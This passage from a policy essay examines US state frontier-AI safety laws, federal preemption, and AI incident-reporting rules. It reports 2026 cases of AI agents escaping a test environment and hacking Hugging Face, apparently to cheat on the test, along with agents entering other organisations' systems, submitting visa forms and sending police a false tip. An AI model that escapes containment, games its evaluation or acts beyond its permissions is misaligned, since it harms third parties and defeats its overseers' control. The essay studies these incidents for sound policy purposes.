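| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Transparency | Redacted safety plan and audit report | Framework, plus a report on each new model with the results of risk assessments |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, where a violation caused harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

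The biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is that SB 53 has no duty of care. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had been careful could have considered whether its safety plan was worse than those of comparable developers, so the best company's precautions would have put legal pressure on the rest. Learned Hand reasoned similarly when he compared the *T. J. Hooper* with tugs that carried radios. Under SB 53, the state mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises.

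Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. SB 1047 required a safety plan to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such rule. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as danger thresholds and security. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and the law did not prohibit this.

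The penalties also shrank. If a model had needed $500 million of computing to train and a violation of SB 1047 had led to someone's death, the state could have sought a civil penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, along with damages. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But the state can seek it before anyone gets hurt, for instance when a company fails to publish its framework.

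SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so people who suffer harm can still sue. A published framework might help them, as OpenAI's Model Spec may help the family of Bowen Wan.

### What the retreat bought

Late amendments in early September 2025 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered and kept assessments of models that companies use internally from the public. Companies instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

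These concessions did not immediately win over the main trade groups. On 11 September the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that some groups might not have had time to react to them. Anthropic supported the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, but passed the final one 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

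The narrower approach of SB 53 probably secured Governor Newsom's signature, although it did not address his first objection to SB 1047, that the bill covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same limit, and its revenue threshold applies its main duties to even fewer companies. It better addressed his complaint about strict standards, because it sets few standards for what a model may do. It also produces the kind of evidence he had said was missing.

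Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. The text also records that major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry practice, so the law required leading companies to do something many of them already did. This fits Braithwaite and Drahos's observation that laws more often follow a business practice than create one. It also fits the pattern in arms control, where rules succeed when those who must obey them give up little.

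It is harder to say whether California gave up more than it had to. Less than a year later, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests the audit requirement could have survived in 2025. But by 2026 the companies had some experience with SB 53, and their models were much more capable.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety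 and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the December version.

The rewrite of the RAISE Act brought New York's law closer to California's. It cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Legislators had already removed a requirement for outside audits.

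New York, however, went further than California in one respect. Its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It can therefore tighten requirements without returning to the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to who is covered. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers must also register with the state every two years and pay for the office that supervises them.

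Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which the state Senate passed by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's transparency requirements and followed their own frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may require on-site reading and restrict note-taking.

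| State | Signed | Main duties begin | Annual outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | December 2025, replaced March 2026 | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, currently a handful of companies. Illinois's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, a year before the law's other main duties, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

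TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that the audit would require subjective judgements without any established national standard. The complaint is reasonable, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and nobody has yet agreed on such standards for AI safety frameworks. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

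The other weakness is that the audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, not whether the plan works. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that helped shape the bill, told reporters that a company could carry out its plan faithfully and still release something dangerous. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes him calling the law "a huge step forward" anyway. The auditor resembles the judges in Edelman's studies who accepted an employer's policy without asking whether it worked. Illinois officials will also see the audit report only with the company's redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read the full version.

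Even so, the Illinois law is good evidence that campaigners can offer a model in one state after another, as Braithwaite and Drahos advise. The Secure AI Project had also sponsored SB 53 in California. New York and Illinois were already considering their own bills when the California experts wrote their report, so no disaster prompted either proposal. By 2026 supporters could point to incidents. Didech cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model. The Illinois legislature voted weeks before the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

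### The fight over preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors joined Democrats in objecting, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The House had offered no federal safety rule in exchange, so keeping the provision would have left almost no AI regulation.

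President Trump tried another route that December. He issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or the courts can. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to National Law Review.

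White House pressure may have worked better on a Republican state. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, which did not become law. The timing suggests that the opposition mattered, but Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and many bills fail there without White House opposition.

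The most serious federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no state law gives an official.

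The dispute is now about whether such a law should override stricter state rules. If Congress required an audit every three years and barred states from requiring more, Illinois would have to give up its annual audits. If states could require more, Illinois could keep them, and only states with weaker rules would have to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November to displace only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

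### One national rule or several experiments

The best argument for a single federal rule is that frontier models are national products whose worst risks are also national. Federal agencies know more than any state about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and much of what they know is secret. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI similarly told Illinois senators that the federal government has the necessary resources, expertise and institutions. The state laws also raise a democratic objection. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 20 percent of the population but 40 percent of the American AI market, so their rules affect people elsewhere who had no vote on them.

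Companies also complain of a patchwork of conflicting state requirements. Frontier safety laws have mostly avoided this so far, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, and New York rewrote its law partly to match. A federal floor would not remove the problem, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. California accepts the argument for uniformity within its own borders. SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a California city could no longer pass such rules as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for recombinant DNA.

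Supporters of state laws often say that states can try different rules and learn which ones work. This worked for data-breach laws, where Kesari could compare the effects of different provisions because some states had adopted them and others had not. But that comparison relied on thousands of companies and millions of customers. The same few AI developers operate in every state, and catastrophes are too rare to count, so nobody will be able to compare disaster rates in Illinois and Ohio. One state can still produce information for all of them, since anyone in the country will be able to read the audit summaries that companies publish because of Illinois's law.

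A better argument for leaving states free to act is that Congress might pass a weak rule that displaces theirs, as it did with cigarette warnings in 1965. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would largely avoid that danger. On present evidence, a floor is a better choice than a ceiling, which states could not exceed, at least until a federal agency has shown that it can enforce a strong rule. The case for a ceiling would be much stronger if state laws began to conflict so that no one could comply with all of them.

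### Money and the November elections

Both sides put money into the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours light national regulation over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

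These sums make endorsements harder to interpret. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill while its president was helping to fund opposition to state regulation. Anthropic's donation was consistent with its lobbying, but the company was also spending money to influence rules for itself and its competitors.

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiener won a seat in the House. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This is weak evidence of demand for frontier safety laws, because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. The election results also don't show how much the campaign money mattered.

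Some clauses that California dropped have reappeared in Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have done. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity after the recent break-ins by AI agents. The state laws passed without a focusing event, but the break-ins may be one for Congress, where several drafts are ready.

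Even with their new majorities, Democrats can't pass federal laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to persuade at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted to override. A federal ceiling on state AI rules also looks unlikely, since Democrats can now block one. That leaves the states, where the party won full control of six more governments and could copy the existing laws.

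### Who advises on the rules

California is the first state that has to put such a law into practice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, is a long guide to doing so. It sets out choices the statute leaves open, such as how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The most immediate choice is which companies the law should cover, because the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on that by 1 January 2027. The guide also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates its own research.

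Scott Singer, the lead writer of this work, had also been a lead writer of the 2025 report, which Cuéllar co-led. Both were explaining how to carry out an approach they had helped design, so the work is not an independent assessment of whether SB 53 was a good idea.

Several contributors have since changed jobs, according to the guide. Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins went to Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, joined OpenAI.

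The charitable view is that few people understand both frontier models and state law, so the same people are bound to be useful in several places. Chen's move is the easiest to defend, because the office has to judge technical reports from some of the richest companies in the world and will do so better with someone who has studied the law closely.

The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to defend, because SB 53 regulates both companies. An expert who hopes to work for a company may soften advice that would cost it money, perhaps without noticing. The guide's recommendations don't look like favours to developers, since better evaluation and fuller incident reports would bring them more scrutiny. But readers can't tell what stronger ones its authors considered and left out. The move to Coefficient Giving raises a different worry, because its main donor was an early investor in Anthropic,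 and people who hope for its grants may hesitate to criticise a former colleague who now works for it.

Listing the new employers helps, but doesn't show when the job talks began. An author who was already negotiating with Anthropic while writing had a conflict of interest, but one who first heard from the company a month after finishing did not. METR now goes further and makes staff withdraw from a review if the company offers them a job. Governments that commission advice on AI rules could require the same of their experts, and could ask them to publish the date of any first approach from a company the rules would cover.

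## How AI incident reporting is being written into rules

The California office that Michael Chen joined receives reports of dangerous AI incidents through a confidential online portal. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and members of the public can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and state officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

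The debate over AI incident reporting is mainly about which events count, how soon a company has to report them and who may read the reports. Few people argue that companies should keep incidents to themselves.

### Collecting incidents and designing a system

Advocates began by collecting incidents themselves. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor conceived in 2018, is a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona. In a note on its site, McGregor argues that companies repeat mistakes because nobody keeps a shared record of them, and credits aviation's safety record to its habit of archiving past failures. By 2024 the database held more than 2,000 reports, mostly about products already in use. It could include only public information, so it did not cover what unreleased models did inside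 a laboratory unless someone disclosed it.

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a shared vocabulary in which an AI incident is an event that led to harm and an AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm. Its non-binding common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that regulators in different countries can compare cases. The Future Society (2026), a think tank, reports that policy specialists at its Athens Roundtable used the OECD's work as a starting point for discussing how governments should prepare for serious incidents.

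In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt and nine colleagues, including Markus Anderljung, proposed that developers tell governments and one another about dangers they foresaw, as well as harm that had already happened. In a voluntary scheme, each company would pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments if it took part in good faith. A company that paid $50 million and got back $10 million a year would lose $30 million if it stopped reporting after two years. However, a company expecting to have embarrassing things to report would probably not join. Kolt and his colleagues recommended that a compulsory scheme include a safe harbor, so that companies would not face liability for taking part.

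Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They define an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have, including near misses, but they found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025. They also identified seven choices that designers of any system have to make. SB 53, signed in September 2025, made them as follows.

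| Choice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping public authorities informed of emerging dangers |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Severe incidents involving frontier models |
| Whether harm must have occurred | Yes, in most cases |
| Compulsion | Compulsory for developers, optional for the public |
| Anonymity | The office knows which developer is reporting, but its yearly summary gives no names |
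| What happens next | The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's |

### What the laws count as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and AGORA's copy of the law gives four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results;
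- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The danger must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

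A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if one is adopted.

According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definition of some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. Before those amendments, a loss of control that hurt nobody would probably have counted.

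The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, as ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) explains. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice gives the companies that signed it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

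From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its definition of an incident is much the same as California's, although state officials can write further rules.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican in Congress, has proposed a federal law requiring companies to report AI incidents within seven days of discovering them. Reportable incidents would include models trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, stolen weights, and evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covered and pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Unlike California's list, Moran's would require a company to report a dangerous ability or attempt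 even if it had harmed nobody. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports, but it was still waiting for a hearing in September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write an argument that a model is safe for national security before they release it. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. This definition would cover unexpected events that a legislated list of harms would miss. It would also encourage vague arguments, because a company that made few specific claims would have fewer incidents to report.

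### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products because it expected the models to stay inside an isolated environment. Their agents escaped, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded source code and other information. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the AI had been looking for secret information that would help it cheat on the test.

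OpenAI initially treated the break-in as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks. It calls the incident the most severe of this kind it has found.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May an OpenAI team had noticed models under test reaching the open internet. The company conceded that some of these warning signs could have prompted an earlier response.

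Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on how SB 53 defines a reportable incident. Nobody was killed or hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause about deceiving the developer could apply. The agents did subvert OpenAI's controls, in a test designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. Their breaking into an outside company without instructions is also fair evidence of a greater catastrophic risk. But the clause requires deception, and published accounts show the agents getting round technical barriers but don't clearly show that they misled OpenAI. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials put the incident below the reporting threshold. Their conclusion is defensible, but it means the law treats a model that tricks its developer as more alarming than one that overpowers its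 developer's defences.

Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the broader SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested, autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The break-in would probably have qualified. New York's legislature used similar wording in the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul's rewrite replaced it.

In Europe the main question is whether the EU AI Act covers incidents during testing. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, describes a dispute over whether that exclusion extends to incidents in pre-release tests. OpenAI had a weaker claim to the exclusion because one of its two models was already public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but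 that future ones may not be. The Act would be much harder to apply to a break-in by an unreleased model alone.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Deadline | Would it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act | In force, but not yet enforceable | Without undue delay; five days under the code | Probably |
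| RAISE Act | Duties begin in 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Moran's bill | Not law | Seven days | Probably, as an attempt to evade oversight |

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that both companies had told the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. By October it was demanding details of the test incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of enforcement. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

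### What companies and legislators asked for

In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal closely matches the Hugging Face break-in but covers little else. It would not cover a model that sent a false report to the police, because the model would not have bypassed any security controls or compromised any confidential information.

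On 4 September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws (Wiener, Bores and Didech) called the incident a warning shot and asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, which independent third parties would verify. KTVU reports that the legislators did not see the pact as a substitute for law, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

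The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already agreed to share information about security flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. They made the agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the institute found few details of how they used the agreement.

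OpenAI later reported unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic said in October that a model practising on a copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

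In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted about 30 accounts from four laboratories between July and October and put the true number above 80. These totals can't show which company is safest, because they depend on how hard each company looked and what it chose to publish.

California then took another legal route. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its poorly secured testing was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of failing to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News'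 *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A state with a narrow reporting law can therefore still act, but a lawsuit begins months after the event and informs the state about one company at a time.

### The federal definition of a control incident

A Trump administration executive order requires federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI agent" in a federal document therefore means an AI agent.

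In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. This came a few days after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The demand carries political weight, but Congress has not passed a law requiring these reports.

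More detailed advice came on 16 October from three federal agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence; and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

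The Hugging Face break-in easily meets the federal definition. The events OpenAI's team noticed in May, when models under test reached the internet without permission, probably meet it too. A reporting duty based on that definition could therefore have produced a report weeks before the break-in, while there was still time to prevent it. The May events fell even further short of SB 53's threshold than the break-in did.

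The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the attack, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The same event can be both, as it was for Hugging Face and OpenAI.

If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not count the event as a control incident. Hoefer defends this distinction because someone is trying to make the tricked agent misbehave, while in a control incident nobody told the system to. The Mitiga executive objects that it excludes attacks that victims still have to deal with. Both points are reasonable, and a reporting form could accommodate them by covering both kinds of event and including a question about the cause.

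All ten practices are voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice on what to do after an incident. Companies should keep tamper-resistant logs and copies of the model, shut down the agents involved, and, before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught the event. They should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, not only the final target. After meeting any legal duties, they should share what they learned with NIST and the NSA.

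The article predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, although the agencies expressly say the practices are not legal guidance. Anaesthetists' monitoring rules gained force in the same way, once lawyers and insurers could cite a written text. The comparison has limits, because most anaesthetists already did what their rules required, while AI developers are still working out how to contain their agents. The agencies have left a severity scale for future work. NIST plans to update its general incident guidance and set up a community of specialists to exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

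### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most complete proposal for closing the gaps came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, recommends that governments:

1. make companies report near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and use inside the company;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
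4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to their source;
5. specify which data developers must keep;
6. try out safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Extending the rules to near misses and internal testing would have made the most difference in 2026, because the warning signs in May and the break-in in July both happened during tests. The requirement for independent investigation addresses a weakness that remained even where reporting worked. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

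Near misses are also the hardest part to write into law, because testers deliberately push models to misbehave. If a company ran 500 million agent sessions a year and one in 100,000 involved an attempt to get round some restriction, reporting every attempt would mean 5,000 reports a year, or about 14 a day. Most would be trivial, and a small state office could easily miss a serious one. NASA's aviation reporting system handles far more reports, but it has decades of experience and specialist analysts. A workable law would need a narrower trigger, such as an agent reaching any system outside its test environment without permission. That rule would have covered the May events, and it would leave companies little room to decide that an event was not serious.

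Requiring developers to fix what went wrong may matter as much as requiring them to report it. American hospitals made changes after only a few of the harmful events that their staff recorded. SB 53 requires the state to review a developer's report, but not to check whether the developer has corrected the problem.

### Who may read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary of the reports that leaves out names. It can pass individual reports to other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

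There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A report may describe a weakness that others could exploit before it is fixed. It may also record what engineers knew and when, which Hoefer observes would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. A company that follows this advice may write an honest account that nobody outside the company reads.

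Bonta's suit makes the problem more pressing. OpenAI published a long account of its failures, including the signals it had missed, and the state sued it a few months later. Other companies may conclude they should publish less. But a safe harbor broad enough to stop the suit would also have excused the testing practices the state calls dangerous, and Hugging Face had done nothing to deserve the break-in.

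The better compromise, as in aviation, is to protect reports of near misses more than reports of events with a victim. If an AI agent has entered someone else's systems, the report could still be kept out of court, but the victim should still be able to get the logs and other underlying facts. Companies would have to keep those logs, so GovAI's recommendation on data matters to victims as well as researchers.

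Anonymity works less well in AI than in aviation. An anonymised pilot's report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a summary that mentions a break-in during a hacking test could immediately identify the company. The state may therefore have to choose between a summary that effectively identifies companies and one too vague to learn from.

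Public disclosure also has uses that confidential reporting lacks. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations, which suggests that one company's admission can prompt another to look or to speak up. Outside researchers can check a published account, and customers can act on it. Confidential reporting is most useful in the first days, before the weakness is fixed, and for near misses. Keeping the basic facts of an actual break-in secret is much harder to justify once the victim has repaired the damage.

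The victim of an AI incident should hear about it first, however much the public is told. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident to the state, but not to the organisation whose systems its model entered. Data-breach laws, by contrast, require companies to write to the people affected.

### Event, detection and notice

Most reporting deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident. A long delay can come before that.

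On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the incident 72 days later, in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay. If SB 53 had covered the incident, Anthropic could have met the 15-day limit.

A shorter deadline would have helped very little. If detection takes 72 days and reporting takes the full 15, the authorities learn of an event after 87 days. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would save 14 days, while halving the detection time would save 36. Slow detection seems to be a general problem. The Mitiga executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

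A deadline that starts at discovery also favors careless companies, because a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring addresses this better than a stricter deadline would, although its wording is too narrow. The law could instead start the deadline when a company reasonably should have known of the danger. Lawyers would argue about what was reasonable, but a company that ignored its own team's warning, as OpenAI nearly did in May, would struggle to claim that it learned of the danger only in July.

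### Open models and reports from outsiders

Some developers cannot detect incidents even if they try. A company that runs a model on its own computers can search its records, as Anthropic did. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer has no record of what it does. SB 53 also applies to developers of powerful open models, but its duty to report an incident within 15 days of discovery has little effect on a company that may never discover one. Someone planning an attack can also choose an open model because the developer cannot monitor its use.

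The most likely sources of information are therefore the organisations that host such models and the people the models harm. Reports from outsiders have already mattered for closed models. Four researchers found that between May and July 2026 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to leave one another links, answers and hints. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color reports that OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report about this activity, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

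The case for taking reports from users is weaker for events that only an expert could recognise. A customer may not know whether a strange reply is harmless or a sign of something worse, and a popular chatbot could generate more complaints than the office receiving them could read. Wei and Heim examine how compulsory reporting thresholds for companies can work alongside voluntary reporting by everyone else, as they already do for medical devices in the United States. The office could ask outsiders for a few checkable facts, such as what the agent did, to which system and on what date, and compare them with companies' records.

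That comparison works only if someone can tell whose agent it was. The DseWiki agents named their maker, but an agent running on a downloaded model could give any name or none. GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents would help with companies that cooperate but do little about users who remove the identifying marks. Several reports of the same behaviour might still reveal a dangerous model when its developer could not see the problem. California's portal already accepts such reports, but SB 53 provides only that the office "may" review them.
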